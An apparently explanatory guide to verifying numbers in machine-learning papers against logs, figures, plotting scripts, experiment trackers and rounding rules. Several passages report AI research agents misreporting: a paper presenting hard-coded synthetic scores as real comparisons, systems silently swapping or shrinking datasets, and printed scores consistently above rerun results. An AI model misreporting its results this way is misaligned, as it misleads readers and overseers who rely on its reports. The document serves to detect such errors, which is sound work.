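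A value read perfectly from a smoothed curve can still disagree with the log. Training curves are often noisy, so plotting tools can replace each value with a weighted average of that value and the earlier ones. Suppose the logged accuracies are 80, 82 and 84, and each smoothed point combines 60% of the previous smoothed point with 40% of the new value. The smoothed values are then 80, 80.8 and 82.1, and the last is almost two points below the logged value. A checker has to smooth the logged values in the same way before comparing them, and may have to try several amounts of smoothing if the paper doesn't state the one it used.

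Authors also draw error bars without saying what they represent, though the length of a bar can be a clue. For the baseline, a bar showing the standard deviation would extend about 5 pixels above the mean, and one showing the standard error about 3. At this scale, misplacing the end of the bar by a pixel or two could make one look like the other.

### How accurately models read charts

Vision-language models can look at a chart and answer questions about it directly, with no separate calibration step. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PlotGround*, tested sixteen of them on 1,119 questions about figures in biology preprints. Each question asked for one plotted value, and the researchers calculated the right answer from data that the authors had released. These are the percentages of answers within 2% and 5% of the true value for some of the models:

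| Model | Within 2% | Within 5% |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.8 | 87.5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 65.7 | 81.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 60.2 | 77.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 38.2 | 62.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol scored highest of the sixteen. Newer models may well do better, but scores could be lower on typical figures because the questions favoured large, uncrowded marks. Even the stricter limit of 2% is loose for checking a log, since it allows an error of 1.7 points on an accuracy of 84.1. With the 5% limit, the answer could be 86.3, which is the new method's score.

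Models tended to answer with the nearest labelled tick. When a bar extended to 4.99 on an axis whose last label was 4, eight of the sixteen models answered 4. Models also had trouble reading values between the ticks of logarithmic axes. One model answered 300 for a value of 252.59. On an axis with 100 pixels for each factor of ten, misplacing the point by less than 8 pixels would cause that 19% error.

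Models read values from a chart more accurately when the values are printed on it. He, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors*, drew 50 charts with and without printed values. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a model from 2025, had an average error of 1.3% with the labels and 7.2% without. It produced a table with the right rows and columns for 194 of 200 other charts, so a correct layout is weak evidence that the values are correct.

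Reading the same chart several times can also help. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, had models extract a table from each chart up to 20 times and took the median of each cell. On charts with many data points and no printed values, this raised five models' scores by 3% to 23%. The spread of the readings also indicates how far to trust each value, and a checker could use it to set a tolerance. The spread wouldn't reveal an error the model makes every time, such as giving the value of the nearest tick.

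People using digitising software do well on most charts but fail badly on a few. Ma and colleagues tested several programs on 60 synthetic line charts, giving each chart an error between 0 and 1, with 1 for an unusable result. The widely used WebPlotDigitizer averaged 0.164, mostly because 8 of its 60 results were unusable. Its error on the other charts works out at about 3.5% of the vertical range. For the best program, Ma and colleagues' own, it was about 1.5%. On an axis spanning 40 points, these errors are 1.4 and 0.6 points.

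Another advantage of digitising software is that a person can see where it went wrong. When the literature-extraction tool in *SALSA* (2026) digitises a chart step by step, users can correct the axis limits, series names and traced curves. They can't do this when the tool uses a vision-language model to read the chart, because the model returns only the final values.

### Figures that store their coordinates

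Many figures in LaTeX papers are vector graphics, which store drawing instructions instead of pixels. A figure is probably a vector graphic if its text can be selected. The file lists the position of every marker and every corner of a line, so these positions don't have to be estimated from an image. It can even contain data points that are completely hidden behind others, according to *Vector graphics extraction and analysis of electrical resistance data in Nature* (2022).

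Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, worked out how precisely a program can recover plotted values from a vector figure. The plotting library turns each value *v* into a position *u* = *av* + *b*, where *a* and *b* depend on the axis. A program can estimate *a* and *b* from the ticks and then solve for *v*. In PDFs, matplotlib, a common Python plotting library, writes marker positions to ten decimal places and line points to six. The ticks limit precision more than these positions do, because the program knows the tick values only from the printed labels. The final error is typically between 0.01% and 0.1% of the axis range.

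On the review team's 40-point axis, that is at most 0.04 points. The baseline's mean and the score of seed 1 are 0.08 points apart, so they could be told apart in a vector figure but not in the 400-pixel image. Other export formats store fewer decimals, and converting a PDF to another vector format before reading it can lose much of the precision. The stored coordinates also describe the curve as drawn, so a smoothed curve yields smoothed values.

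### Checking the script that drew the figure

A checker with access to the team's files has a better option than reading the chart, which is to find the script that drew it. The LaTeX source contains a command such as `\includegraphics{figures/accuracy.pdf}`, and a search for `accuracy.pdf` in the code should lead to the script that saved it:

```
scores = []
for seed in (1, 2, 3):
    with open(f"baseline/seed_{seed}/results.json") as f:
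        scores.append(json.load(f)["test_accuracy"])
plt.bar("Baseline", 100 * sum(scores) / len(scores))
plt.savefig("figures/accuracy.pdf")
```

This excerpt shows which runs, metric, split and averaging rule produced the bar. The checker can compare the three values with the training logs and repeat the calculation, which gives exactly 84.06. It should also look for steps that change the data between the logs and the bar, such as smoothing, dropping failed runs or selecting the best seed.

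Zhang and colleagues measured how much it helps to have the data behind a figure. They gave a coding agent, Claude Code, the text of each paper and 500 questions about plotted values. When it also had the figures, it answered 90.0% of the questions correctly to within 5%, often by enlarging the image and measuring pixels. When it had the source tables instead, it answered 97.4% correctly at about a quarter of the cost. The typical error among its correct answers was 0.39% with the figures and 0.001% with the tables.

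Sometimes the script contains the numbers, in a line such as `scores = [84.1, 86.3]`. The authors may have copied them correctly from the logs, but the checker still has to treat each one as a claim and look for its source. Chen and colleagues found a worse case in a paper written mainly by an AI system. The paper reported that its method beat others on real datasets, but the code contained no such comparison. Instead, it had a typed-in list of scores beginning with 0.85 and a comment stating that the data was synthetic and for demonstration.

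Their checker, FabScore, can also catch this kind of problem in figures, because it treats a label such as "Validation accuracy over training steps" as a claim. It inspects the code, and runs it if necessary, to check the claim. This can reveal that a curve came from simulated data or from the training split, without anyone reading a value off the chart. It might miss a single bar at the wrong height.

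The figure in the paper may also be older than the script or the data. Zhang and colleagues found eight figures that did not match the data their authors had released. In one, a bar ended at about 7.7 where the data gave 8.28. A checker can test for this by rerunning the plotting script and comparing the new figure with the published one, using the stored coordinates if both are vector graphics. If the script no longer runs, a vision-language model can do a rougher comparison. For all eight figures, GPT-5.6 Sol's reading matched the drawing, not the data, so comparing its reading with the data would have exposed the mismatch.

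## How are experiment logs turned into searchable evidence?

Once a checker has a list of claims, it needs a list of what the experiments recorded to compare them with. The checker's indexer reads the result files and builds this list of evidence entries. It has to select reliable files and determine which nearby words identify each number.

### Three files and their entries

Suppose the review team's folder `baseline/seed_1` contains three files. The first, `results.json`, holds the final scores:

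```
{"config": {"dataset": "reviews", "learning_rate": 0.001, "seed": 1},
 "test_accuracy": 0.8398, "test_loss": 0.3987}
```

The second, `history.csv`, has a row for each epoch and split. These are its header and last row:

```
epoch,split,accuracy,loss
12,validation,0.8479,0.3921
```

The third, `train.log`, is a copy of what the program printed to the console, including this line:

```
epoch 12/12 train_acc 0.9312 val_acc 0.8479 time 41.6s
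```

The checker that Alfaqeeh and colleagues built finds the identifying text differently in each format. For JSON it takes the names that lead to the value, for CSV the column header and the first few fields of the row, and for a log the entire line. Some of the resulting entries are:

| File | Value | Identifying text |
|---|---|---|
| `results.json` | 0.8398 | `test_accuracy` |
| `results.json` | 0.001 | `config`, `learning_rate` |
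| `history.csv` | 0.8479 | `accuracy`, `12`, `validation` |
| `train.log` | 0.8479 | the whole line |
| `train.log` | 41.6 | the whole line |

The checker also adds the words in the file path, which is the only place where the method appears. If someone moved `results.json` to a folder called `old`, its entries would no longer show that they belong to the baseline. The dataset is missing even with the path, because "reviews" is stored beside the score rather than among the names leading to it. An indexer could fix this by copying the dataset and seed from the configuration into every entry from the same run.

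Log lines are the hardest to interpret. Every number in the example line is stored with the same text, so the entry for the training accuracy, 0.9312, also contains `val_acc`. Pairing each number with the name just before it would help, but scripts print their results in different formats. Logs also contain many numbers that aren't results. In one paper that Alfaqeeh and colleagues examined, a reported overhead multiplier of 1.57 matched only a timing line, `one_step 1.57 s`.

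The validation accuracy of 0.8479 appears in two files, but the program measured it only once. A checker therefore shouldn't treat two matching entries as independent confirmation.

After reading the files, the checker sorts the entries by value so it can find those in a narrow range, such as 0.8405 to 0.8415, without scanning the whole list for every claim.

### Why the paper can't be its own evidence

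Alfaqeeh and colleagues index only machine-written JSON, CSV, log, output and plain-text files, and two close variants of JSON and CSV. They exclude code, Markdown notes, the paper's source and any rendered copy of it, and the logs LaTeX writes when it builds the PDF.

Indexing a rendered copy of the paper as evidence would do the most damage. Suppose an agent converts its finished PDF to `paper.txt` to check the layout, and the indexer reads that file. Every number in the paper then has a perfect match, surrounded by the same words as the claim. An invented accuracy of 91.7% would look better supported than a real result matched to its log entry, because log entries rarely share so many words with the paper. LaTeX build logs cause a similar problem, since their warnings can quote lines from the paper.

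Both kinds of file are easy to include by accident because they end in `.txt` and `.log`. Alfaqeeh and colleagues noticed during labelling that their checker was indexing these files. They removed them before drawing their final test sample, and the correction didn't change the results on the held-out part of the earlier sample.

They exclude code and notes because a number that an agent typed into a script or a README file only restates the result. Filtering by file type is imperfect, though, because an agent could type its scores into a CSV file by hand and the indexer would accept them. To catch this, a checker would have to find the script that wrote the file or compare the file with the training logs.

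### Bulk data

Suppose the team saves the model's predicted probability for each of the 10,000 test reviews. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about ten of them will fall between 0.8405 and 0.8415 and match a reported accuracy of 84.1%, even though none of them is an accuracy.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues flag entries as bulk data if they come from a JSON array of more than 20 numbers, a table of more than 200 rows, or a log line with more than 10 numbers. Their checker ignores flagged entries when it looks for a claim's source, so it could miss a real result, such as the best validation score in a training history of 300 epochs. In their labelled sample, however, all 158 traceable claims still had a matching entry with this rule applied.

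### What experiment trackers store

Many teams send their results to an experiment tracker, a tool that collects metrics from running scripts and displays them in charts and tables. Trackers such as Weights & Biases and MLflow provide both a metric's history, which contains the values logged during training, and its summary, which is a single value for the whole run.

According to Weights & Biases' *Log summary metrics*, a metric's summary is the last value logged unless the script specifies another statistic, such as the maximum. Suppose the baseline's validation accuracy for seed 1 peaks at 0.8512 in epoch 9 and ends at 0.8479 in epoch 12. The default summary is 0.8479, so if the paper reports the best checkpoint's accuracy of 85.1%, a checker that indexes only summaries won't find it.

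For each metric, the "Get Run" request in MLflow's *REST API* returns the value with the latest timestamp, or the highest value if several share that timestamp. If a script uploaded all twelve epochs under one timestamp, the request would return the best accuracy but the worst loss. A separate request, "Get Metric History", returns every value.

Even a request for a run's history may return only part of it. According to Weights & Biases' *Import and export data*, `run.history()` returns a sample of 500 points by default, while `run.scan_history()` returns them all. In a post on the company's forum, *Run.history() returns different values on almost each call*, a user found that the highest score from `run.history()` didn't match the highest score in a chart's exported data. CSV exports can also omit steps, so the company's *Why are steps missing from a CSV metric export* recommends downloading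 the full history in Parquet, a binary table format.

TensorBoard, another widely used tool, reads metrics from files that the training script writes. By default, it loads at most 1,000 values per curve. If there are more, it keeps the latest and picks the rest at random. If a script logs 10,000 values, a peak that lasts for one step has about a 10% chance of being loaded. The user who asked *tensorboard doesnt show all data points* found peaks missing from both the chart and the exported CSV. The option `--samples_per_plugin` raises the limit.

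Charts are a poor source even when the data behind them is complete. Weights & Biases' *Point aggregation* explains that, by default, the line in the platform's charts connects the last value from each group of steps. Users can smooth the line further. An indexer should therefore read the full history instead of the chart.

Trackers also hold much of the information that identifies a run:

| | Weights & Biases | MLflow |
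|---|---|---|
| Settings | `run.config` | parameters ("params") |
| Seed | in the settings, if the script logs it | in the settings, if the script logs it |
| Code version | `run.commit` | recorded for some runs |
| Launch command | `wandb-metadata.json` | name of the launching file |

The code version is usually a Git commit hash, which identifies a saved version of the code. MLflow's older documentation lists the hash only for runs launched as an "MLflow Project", a packaged form of the code. The hash doesn't cover edits the team made after its last commit, so two runs with the same hash may have used different code.

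The two tools differ in what users can change after logging. MLflow never overwrites a metric value and rejects changes to parameters. Weights & Biases lets users edit both the configuration and the summary of a finished run, and its documentation includes an example that sets an old run's accuracy to 0.9. Editing a summary value overwrites the previous one. A checker can compare the summary with the last value in the history and, if they differ, look in the code for a reason.

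### Common defects in logs

The simplest defect is an overwritten file. If a script trains a model with three seeds in a loop and saves each score to `results.json`, only the third seed's score remains. The paper's average may be correct, but nobody can recalculate it.

Stale results are harder to notice. Suppose the team fixes a bug in its scoring code and reruns the new method but not the baseline. The baseline's old file still matches the number in the paper, so the comparison combines scores from two versions of the code. File dates can reveal this, unless copying the folder has reset them. A tracker may also replace part of a run's record. Weights & Biases' *Rewind a run* describes how, when a user restarts a run from an earlier step, the tool cuts the history back to that step, recalculates the summary, and archives the original.

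An indexer should store each run's status, because a crashed run can look like a finished one. If the baseline runs out of memory at epoch 7, the metrics it has already logged remain visible, and its latest accuracy looks like a final result. However, a run marked "crashed" isn't always incomplete. Weights & Biases' *Why is my run showing as crashed?* notes that a long network outage can produce the same status while training continues, and the user can upload the missing steps later.

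Deleted runs may not appear in an ordinary search. MLflow hides them by default and returns at most 1,000 runs unless the request sets another limit, so an indexer has to request the deleted runs and fetch any remaining pages. Weights & Biases lets users restore a deleted run for only seven days, according to its *How can I recover deleted runs?*. If a team runs four seeds, deletes the worst one and reports three, the remaining files may match the paper perfectly.

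Sometimes a logged value's label is too vague to identify what was measured. A file that contains only `accuracy: 0.8398` doesn't show whether the score comes from the validation or test split. MLflow can store a dataset name and a digest, a short code calculated from the data, with each metric, but both are optional. The step is also optional, and Cloudera's *CML Experiment Tracking through MLflow API* lists its default as zero, so a script that doesn't set it can log twelve epochs as step 0. Depending on how MLflow stores its data, it may also replace an infinite loss with the largest number the format can hold.

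Other values are stored in formats that a text-based indexer can't read. Scientific programs often save arrays in binary files. Weights & Biases does the same with arrays that a script adds to the summary, and keeps only statistics such as the mean and minimum in readable form. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker doesn't read binary files or databases, so someone would have to convert them first.

A program may also print a score to the console without saving it, and the score disappears when the window closes. AI agents can similarly lose values by calculating them while writing the paper without saving them. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 claims by Claude Opus 5.5 that their checker hadn't certified, and found that some of the values had been calculated this way and appeared in no file.

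Finally, a record can be too large to process. Alfaqeeh and colleagues' checker couldn't handle 33 of the 135 submissions in the *Into the Unknown* benchmark. Sixteen exceeded the 10 GB storage limit, 15 ran past a time limit of 20 to 40 minutes because of very large result files, and 2 failed for other reasons. The final results cover all 15 of Kimi K3's submissions but only 4 of GPT-6-Astra's, which makes comparisons between agents less certain.

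Some of the slow submissions might have been avoidable. The checker's verdicts never depend on bulk entries, so it could stop reading a CSV file once it passed 200 rows. It would still have to read huge console logs in full, because a final score may be on the last line.

### The minimum record

Most of these defects are easy to prevent when the experiment runs and hard to repair afterwards. A script can save each score as a record like this:

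```
{"run_id": "baseline-7f3a", "code_version": "9c1e07b", "seed": 1,
 "config": {"method": "baseline", "dataset": "reviews",
            "learning_rate": 0.001},
 "split": "test", "metric": "accuracy", "step": 12, "value": 0.8398}
```

Besides the value, the record has seven fields, and a checker needs each of them to answer a different question:

| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Run identifier | Which execution produced the value, even if someone moves the file? |
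| Configuration | Is this the method and dataset that the paper describes? |
| Seed | Do three scores come from three seeds, or from one seed repeated? |
| Split | Is this a training, validation or test score? |
| Metric name | Is the number an accuracy, a loss or something else? |
| Step | Does the score come from the final checkpoint or an earlier one? |
| Code version | Did the runs in a comparison use the same code? |

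With these fields, a checker guesses far less when several entries match the same claim. Each execution should have a new identifier, and the script should append records to the file without replacing old ones.

The dataset's name alone may not be enough to identify the data used. Luo and colleagues found that two automated research systems sometimes used only part of the dataset they were given, or generated their own, without mentioning it in the paper. Recording the number of examples and a digest of the data would expose either change.

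Yin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, propose a more detailed record for AI agents. Every table, log, code version and claim would have its own permanent identifier and a hash, a short code that changes if the contents change. Each score would be attached to the object it measures, because one run may produce several objects. For example, if the baseline run saves checkpoints after epochs 9 and 12, each checkpoint needs its own test accuracy. Agents would also record the link from each claim to its evidence at the writing stage.

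## How close must the logged value be to the printed one?

Papers usually print fewer digits than the log contains, so the printed value rarely equals the logged one exactly. For the review team's new method, the log has a mean test accuracy of 0.8634, and the paper prints 86.3%. A checker needs a rule that accepts this pair but still rejects a score from a different experiment.

### The rounding interval

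Rounding to one decimal changes a number by at most 0.05, so any value from 86.25 to 86.35 could appear in print as 86.3. This range is the rounding interval. Fazekas and Kovács (2023), in *Testing the Consistency of Performance Scores Reported for Binary Classification Problems*, likewise treat a printed 0.945 as a true value between 0.9445 and 0.9455. The interval for a number printed with *d* decimals extends half a unit of the last decimal place in each direction.

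Alfaqeeh and colleagues turn this into a test. If the paper prints *v* and the log contains *u*, the two match when

|λu − v| ≤ ½ × 10⁻ᵈ × (1 + 10⁻⁹)

The multiplier λ is 1 for any number that isn't a percentage. For a percentage, the checker tries both 1 and 100, because a log may store either 86.34 or 0.8634. If the printed value is 86.3% and the logged value is 0.8634, *d* is 1 and the limit is 0.05. Multiplying the logged value by 100 gives 86.34, which is 0.04 away from 86.3, so the values match. The score of seed 1 alone, 0.8612, becomes 86.12, which is 0.18 away and doesn't match.

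The last factor in the formula allows for the way computers store numbers. Suppose the log contains 86.35 and the paper prints 86.4. The gap is exactly 0.05, but Python calculates it as 0.05000000000001137 because it stores most decimal fractions approximately. Without the last factor, the checker would reject a correct number.

Trying two multipliers can produce false matches. A printed error rate of 0.84% should match a logged 0.0084, but it also matches the baseline's accuracy of 0.8398 when λ is 1. Tables can cause missed matches, because the percent sign is often in the caption. If the extractor doesn't carry it over to each cell, the checker will compare 86.3 with 0.8634 directly and find no match. In scientific notation, the unit of the last place depends on the exponent, so half a unit for 1.57 × 10⁻³ is 0.005 × 10⁻³.

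### Ties and binary fractions

A logged value can fall exactly halfway between two printable ones, and programs round such ties differently. According to the *Rounding options* documentation for the R package roundwork, Excel, SPSS, SAS and Matlab round ties away from zero, so 86.25 becomes 86.3. R, Python and NumPy round to the neighbour whose last digit is even, which gives 86.2. Stata always rounds ties up, so −2.5 becomes −2, whereas Excel gives −3.

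Ties are fairly common in machine learning. With 10,000 test reviews, an accuracy in percent has at most two decimals, and one in ten possible scores has a 5 in the second decimal place, which makes it a tie when the paper rounds to one decimal.

Binary storage makes rounding harder to predict. *Floating Point Arithmetic*, in Python's official tutorial, notes that `round(2.675, 2)` gives 2.67, although both tie-breaking rules would give 2.68. The computer stores 2.675 as a slightly smaller number, so there is no tie and it rounds down. Programs with the same rule can also disagree, as when R rounds 1.05 to 1.0 and Python rounds it to 1.1.

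A checker can ignore all this by accepting both ends of the interval. roundwork does so by default, and its documentation says users usually don't need to find out which software produced a paper's numbers. The "≤" in Alfaqeeh and colleagues' formula has the same effect.

### Truncation and rounding twice

Some scripts cut off the extra digits instead of rounding. The expression `int(1000 * acc) / 10` turns an accuracy of 0.8637 into 86.3, where rounding would give 86.4. The logged value is 0.07 percentage points away from the printed one, so it fails the half-unit rule. If the checker knows the script truncates, it should accept logged values from 86.3 to just under 86.4. If the script might have rounded all values down or all values up, the checker has to allow a full unit on both sides, from 86.2 to 86.4.

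Kovács and Fazekas (2023) allow the full unit by default in *mlscorecheck*, a software package that looks for impossible scores. The wide interval suits that purpose because it protects authors from false accusations. For a log checker, which mostly confirms numbers, the narrow interval is the cautious choice because doubling the width roughly doubles the number of unrelated log entries that can match by chance.

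It seems better to start with half a unit and widen the interval only if there is evidence of truncation, such as a line in the code or several numbers in the same paper that match only if truncated. Sometimes a single number can rule out truncation. The baseline's mean is 84.06, which would truncate to 84.0, so the printed 84.1 suggests the team rounded.

Rounding twice can also push a number out of its interval. Suppose the exact mean is 0.86346. A script prints it as 0.8635, and the writer then rounds 86.35% up to 86.4%, whereas rounding once would have given 86.3%. The first rounding can add an error of half a unit in its last place, here 0.005 points, so a limit of 0.055 points instead of 0.05 covers both steps. The checker doesn't need the wider limit if it can find the intermediate 0.8635 in a file.

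Occasionally the log has fewer digits than the paper. A console line that shows `acc 0.86` is compatible with any accuracy between 85.5% and 86.5%, so it can't confirm a printed 86.3%. The checker should look for a file with more digits, and if there is none, record the line as compatible but not as a match.

### Missing zeros and changed units

Python prints 0.860 as 0.86 unless the script specifies the number of decimals. The checker then counts two decimals instead of three and accepts anything from 0.855 to 0.865, a range ten times too wide. The right value still matches, but more wrong values do too. If the other numbers in the column have three decimals, the checker can assume that this one was also rounded to three.

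A checker can also drop the zeros itself. The rounding function described in *Reconstruct rounding bounds*, from another R package called scrutiny, requires the printed number as text unless the user specifies the number of digits.

Zeros at the end of a whole number leave its precision unclear. A printed throughput of 3,300 reviews per second might be exact to the last digit or rounded to the nearest hundred. If it was rounded to the nearest hundred, the interval is 3,250 to 3,350, and a rule based only on decimal places would wrongly reject a logged value of 3,311.

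Units can differ as well. If the paper reports 41.6 milliseconds and the log contains 0.04158 seconds, the checker has to multiply the logged value by 1,000 before comparing. The gap is then 0.02 milliseconds, well within the limit. Meng and colleagues' verifier converts between percentages and fractions and between milliseconds and seconds. A checker should apply a conversion only when there is a reason for it in the paper or the log.

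### Percentage tolerances

Instead of using the printed decimals, a checker can accept any logged value within a fixed percentage of the printed one. Meng and colleagues' verifier allows a 5% difference. These are the ranges that the different rules accept for a printed 86.3:

| Rule | Accepted values |
|---|---|
| Rounding, half a unit | 86.25 to 86.35 |
| Rounded twice, first to 0.01 points | 86.245 to 86.355 |
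| Truncated | 86.3 to just under 86.4 |
| Rounding method unknown, full unit | 86.2 to 86.4 |
| 5% tolerance | 82.0 to 90.6 |

The 5% range is 86 times as wide as the rounding interval. It includes the baseline's 84.1, the earlier system's 85.2 and the test scores of all six runs. If the writer had accidentally swapped the two methods' results, both numbers would still pass the check.

The same tolerance is too strict for very small numbers. A spread printed as 0.5 might be 0.46 in the log, which rounds correctly but differs by 8%. A 5% tolerance is narrower than the rounding interval for any number with one significant digit, and a 1% tolerance is narrower even for a printed gain of 2.2. A printed 0.0 can match only an exact zero, however large the percentage.

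Meng and colleagues had some justification for a loose rule, because their verifier checks only the log line attached to each sentence and the three lines on either side. The tolerance doesn't have to pick one entry out of thousands, and it can still catch large mistakes, such as a misplaced decimal point. But the baseline's score could easily be within three lines of the new method's, and a loose rule could accept one in place of the other. The rounding interval would have worked here too, since only rounding should separate a number from its own log line. The verifier's low failure rate shows that few numbers were far from the logged values, but not that the rest were copied correctly.

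Another result from the same study suggests that a 5% tolerance can hide real errors. When the researchers reran the programs behind papers by several AI systems, they confirmed 13 cases in which the paper's main score differed too much from the new one. Nine of the gaps were under 5%. The researchers thought these could plausibly come from random variation between runs, but the printed scores were consistently better, and random variation alone should make some of them worse than the rerun scores.

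A percentage tolerance is easier to defend when the printed number is an estimate, such as a value read from a chart. The percentage should then be based on the measured error of the method used to read the value.

### Comparing with a new run

Everything so far applies when the checker compares the paper with a stored value. If the checker compares it with a new run instead, the score may also change because of a different seed, different hardware or randomness in the scoring program, so the tolerance has to reflect how much the scores vary.

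Meng and colleagues scored each submitted program five times and accepted the paper's number if its relative difference from the new scores was no more than

max(1%, 3σ / |s̄|)

where *s̄* is the mean of the five scores and σ is their standard deviation. A program with noisy scores gets a wider tolerance, and one with stable scores still gets 1%.

One of the papers, written by the research system AutoResearchClaw, reported a score of 3,311 on a scheduling task. The mean of the new scores was 3,214, so the paper narrowly failed, with a gap of 97 points, or about 3% of the mean. Meng and colleagues don't give σ for this case, but it must have been below about 32, because the gap was more than 3σ. If σ had been 30, the tolerance would have been 90 points and the highest acceptable score 3,304. If σ had been 5, 3σ would have been only 15 points, so the 1% minimum of 32 points would have applied.

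The rule can accept a wide range of values when the scores vary. The baseline in the review example has a standard deviation of 0.49 points across its three seeds, so the rule accepts anything from 82.6 to 85.5. The range for the new method is 84.5 to 88.2. A new run with an accuracy of 85.0 would therefore count as a successful reproduction of either the baseline or the new method.

A minimum tolerance such as 1% matters when σ is close to zero. CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents rerun the code of published papers, accepted answers within a 95% prediction interval calculated from three manual runs of each task. Such an interval should contain the next result 95% of the time. Some programs gave the same result in every run, so the interval had no width. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a post from December 2025, explains that the grader then marked correct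 answers as wrong because of tiny floating-point differences. This problem and some ambiguous questions affected eight tasks. Regrading them, and removing one task that nobody could reproduce any more, raised the score of an agent running Claude Opus 4.5 from 78% to 95%. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) later introduced a corrected version of the benchmark.

With three runs, the interval can also be too wide. The standard formula then gives the mean plus or minus about five standard deviations. For the baseline, this is 81.6 to 86.5, which includes the new method's 86.3.

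More runs give a better estimate of σ, but no tolerance works well if the score depends on the machine. Meng and colleagues excluded one of their five tasks from this check because its score included the program's running time. Comparing the paper with the original result files first, when they exist, avoids this problem because stored scores don't change.

### Scores that no count can produce

A checker can sometimes reject a printed number without any log. An accuracy is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test items, *n*, so it has to be a multiple of 1/*n*.

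Suppose the review team also tests its new method on 150 reviews in Spanish and reports an accuracy of 86.3%. No whole number of correct answers gives that figure, because 129 out of 150 is 86.0% and 130 is 86.7%. Averaging over three seeds wouldn't explain it either, because the total would then be out of 450, where 388 correct answers give 86.2% and 389 give 86.4%.

GRIM, the test for impossible averages mentioned earlier, uses the same arithmetic. It applies to averages of whole numbers, such as questionnaire ratings. If 16 people's ratings have a reported mean of 7.10, they would have to add up to 113.6, which is impossible for whole numbers. The nearest possible totals, 113 and 114, give means of 7.0625 and 7.125, neither of which rounds to 7.10. Because 7.125 is halfway between 7.12 and 7.13, either could be the printed value, and a checker that assumed ties always round up would wrongly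 reject 7.12.

The test works best on small samples. There are 1,001 percentages with one decimal place from 0 to 100, but accuracy on 150 items can take only 151 of those values, so about 85% are impossible. With the team's 10,000 test reviews, all 1,001 are possible, so the test can't reject any.

Checking several metrics together can catch errors that checking each one separately would miss. In an example by Kovács and Fazekas, a test set has 100 positive and 1,000 negative items, and a model classifies 81 of the positives and 850 of the negatives correctly. Its accuracy is 931/1,100, or 0.8464. A reported accuracy of 0.8474 would be impossible, since one more correct answer gives 0.8473. An accuracy of 0.8473 is possible on its own, but not together with the model's reported sensitivity of 0.81 and F1 score of 0.4894. That sensitivity means 81 positives were correct, so the extra correct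 answer would have to be a negative, which would raise F1 to 0.4909.

A checker can apply the test to logged values too. The log in the previous section gives the baseline a validation accuracy of 0.8479 on a split of 5,000 reviews. But 4,239 correct answers give 0.8478 and 4,240 give 0.8480, so this can't be a plain accuracy over all 5,000 reviews. A common explanation is that the script averaged the accuracies of small batches of reviews, which gives extra weight to the reviews in a smaller last batch. The split might also differ in size from what the paper states. An impossible value is therefore a reason to read the scoring code before suspecting that someone invented the number.

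### Claims that give a limit

Some claims have no rounding interval because they state only a limit. "Over 85%" is true if the logged accuracy is above 0.85, so the new method's 0.8634 supports it. The checker should use the unrounded value here. An accuracy of 0.8497 prints as 85.0% but isn't over 85%.

An unrelated logged value can easily satisfy a limit. The baseline's training accuracy of 0.9312 is also over 85%, as are many other entries in a typical log. The checker therefore has to use the context to decide which run, metric and split the sentence describes before it tests the limit.

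"Up to 87%" normally reports the highest of several results, so the checker should find the highest score in the group and see whether it rounds to 87. If the checker treated 87% as a strict limit, the claim would fail, because the new method's best seed scored 0.8703. For "about 86%", accepting anything from 85% to 87%, a full unit on either side, is a reasonable starting point.

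## How are differences, percentages and other computed numbers checked?

Many numbers in a results section are derived quantities, calculated from logged values, such as the review team's "gain of 2.2 points". No run produced that number and it may not be in any file, so a checker has to find the values behind it, work out the formula and repeat the calculation.

### Common formulas

Let *a* be the baseline's mean test accuracy, 0.8406, and *b* the new method's, 0.8634. Suppose also that one epoch takes the baseline 41.6 seconds, including 5.2 seconds for loading data, and takes the new method 30.4 seconds. These are the usual derived quantities:

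| Derived quantity | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in points | 100(*b* − *a*) | 2.28 points |
| Relative gain | 100(*b* − *a*) / *a* | 2.7% |
| Error reduction | 100(*b* − *a*) / (1 − *a*) | 14.3% |
| Speed-up | old time / new time | 1.37 times as fast |
| Ratio | *x* / *y* | 0.88, for the two losses (0.348 and 0.396) |
| Share | 100 × part / whole | 12.5% of an epoch goes on loading data |

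The first three rows describe the same result. "Cuts errors by 14%" and "gains 2.3 points" are both correct, but the first sounds much better. For the same gain in points, the percentage reduction in errors grows as accuracy approaches 100%. For example, going from 99.0% to 99.5% is a gain of half a point, but it halves the errors.

Authors often leave the formula unclear. "Improves accuracy by 2.3%" should mean a relative gain, but many people write it when they mean percentage points. Here it must mean points, because the relative gain calculated from the logs is 2.7%. Speed claims can be confused in a similar way, since the new method is 37% faster but takes 27% less time.

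A writer can also mistakenly divide the 2.28-point gain by the new method's accuracy instead of the baseline's, which gives 2.6%. But correctly dividing the rounded gain of 2.2 by the rounded baseline of 84.1 also gives 2.6%, so a checker can't tell from that number alone whether the writer made a mistake.

### Why correct numbers can disagree

The team's gain is 2.3 points when calculated from the exact means but 2.2 when calculated from the printed ones. A checker can find out how large such a disagreement can get by using interval arithmetic, which is calculation with ranges instead of single numbers.

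The rounding intervals of the two scores are 86.25 to 86.35 and 84.05 to 84.15. The smallest possible difference is 86.25 − 84.15, or 2.10 points, and the largest is 86.35 − 84.05, or 2.30 points. The relative gain ranges from 86.25/84.15 − 1 to 86.35/84.05 − 1, or about 2.5% to 2.7%.

Error reduction needs more care because *a* appears twice in the formula and has to take the same value in both places. Rewriting the formula as 1 − (new error rate / old error rate) makes this easier because each rate appears only once. The new error rate is between 13.65% and 13.75% and the old one between 15.85% and 15.95%, so the reduction is between 13.2% and 14.4%.

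These ranges can be very wide when the inputs are small. If a paper reports that errors fell from 1.2% to 0.9%, the reduction looks like 25% but could be anywhere from 17% to 32%. The printed scores are then almost useless for checking a claimed reduction, so the checker needs the logged values.

With the logs available, a checker can follow this rule:

1. Calculate the quantity from the unrounded logged values. If the result rounds to the printed number, accept it.
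2. If it doesn't, round the inputs as the paper prints them and calculate again. If that result fits, accept the number and note that the writer used rounded inputs.
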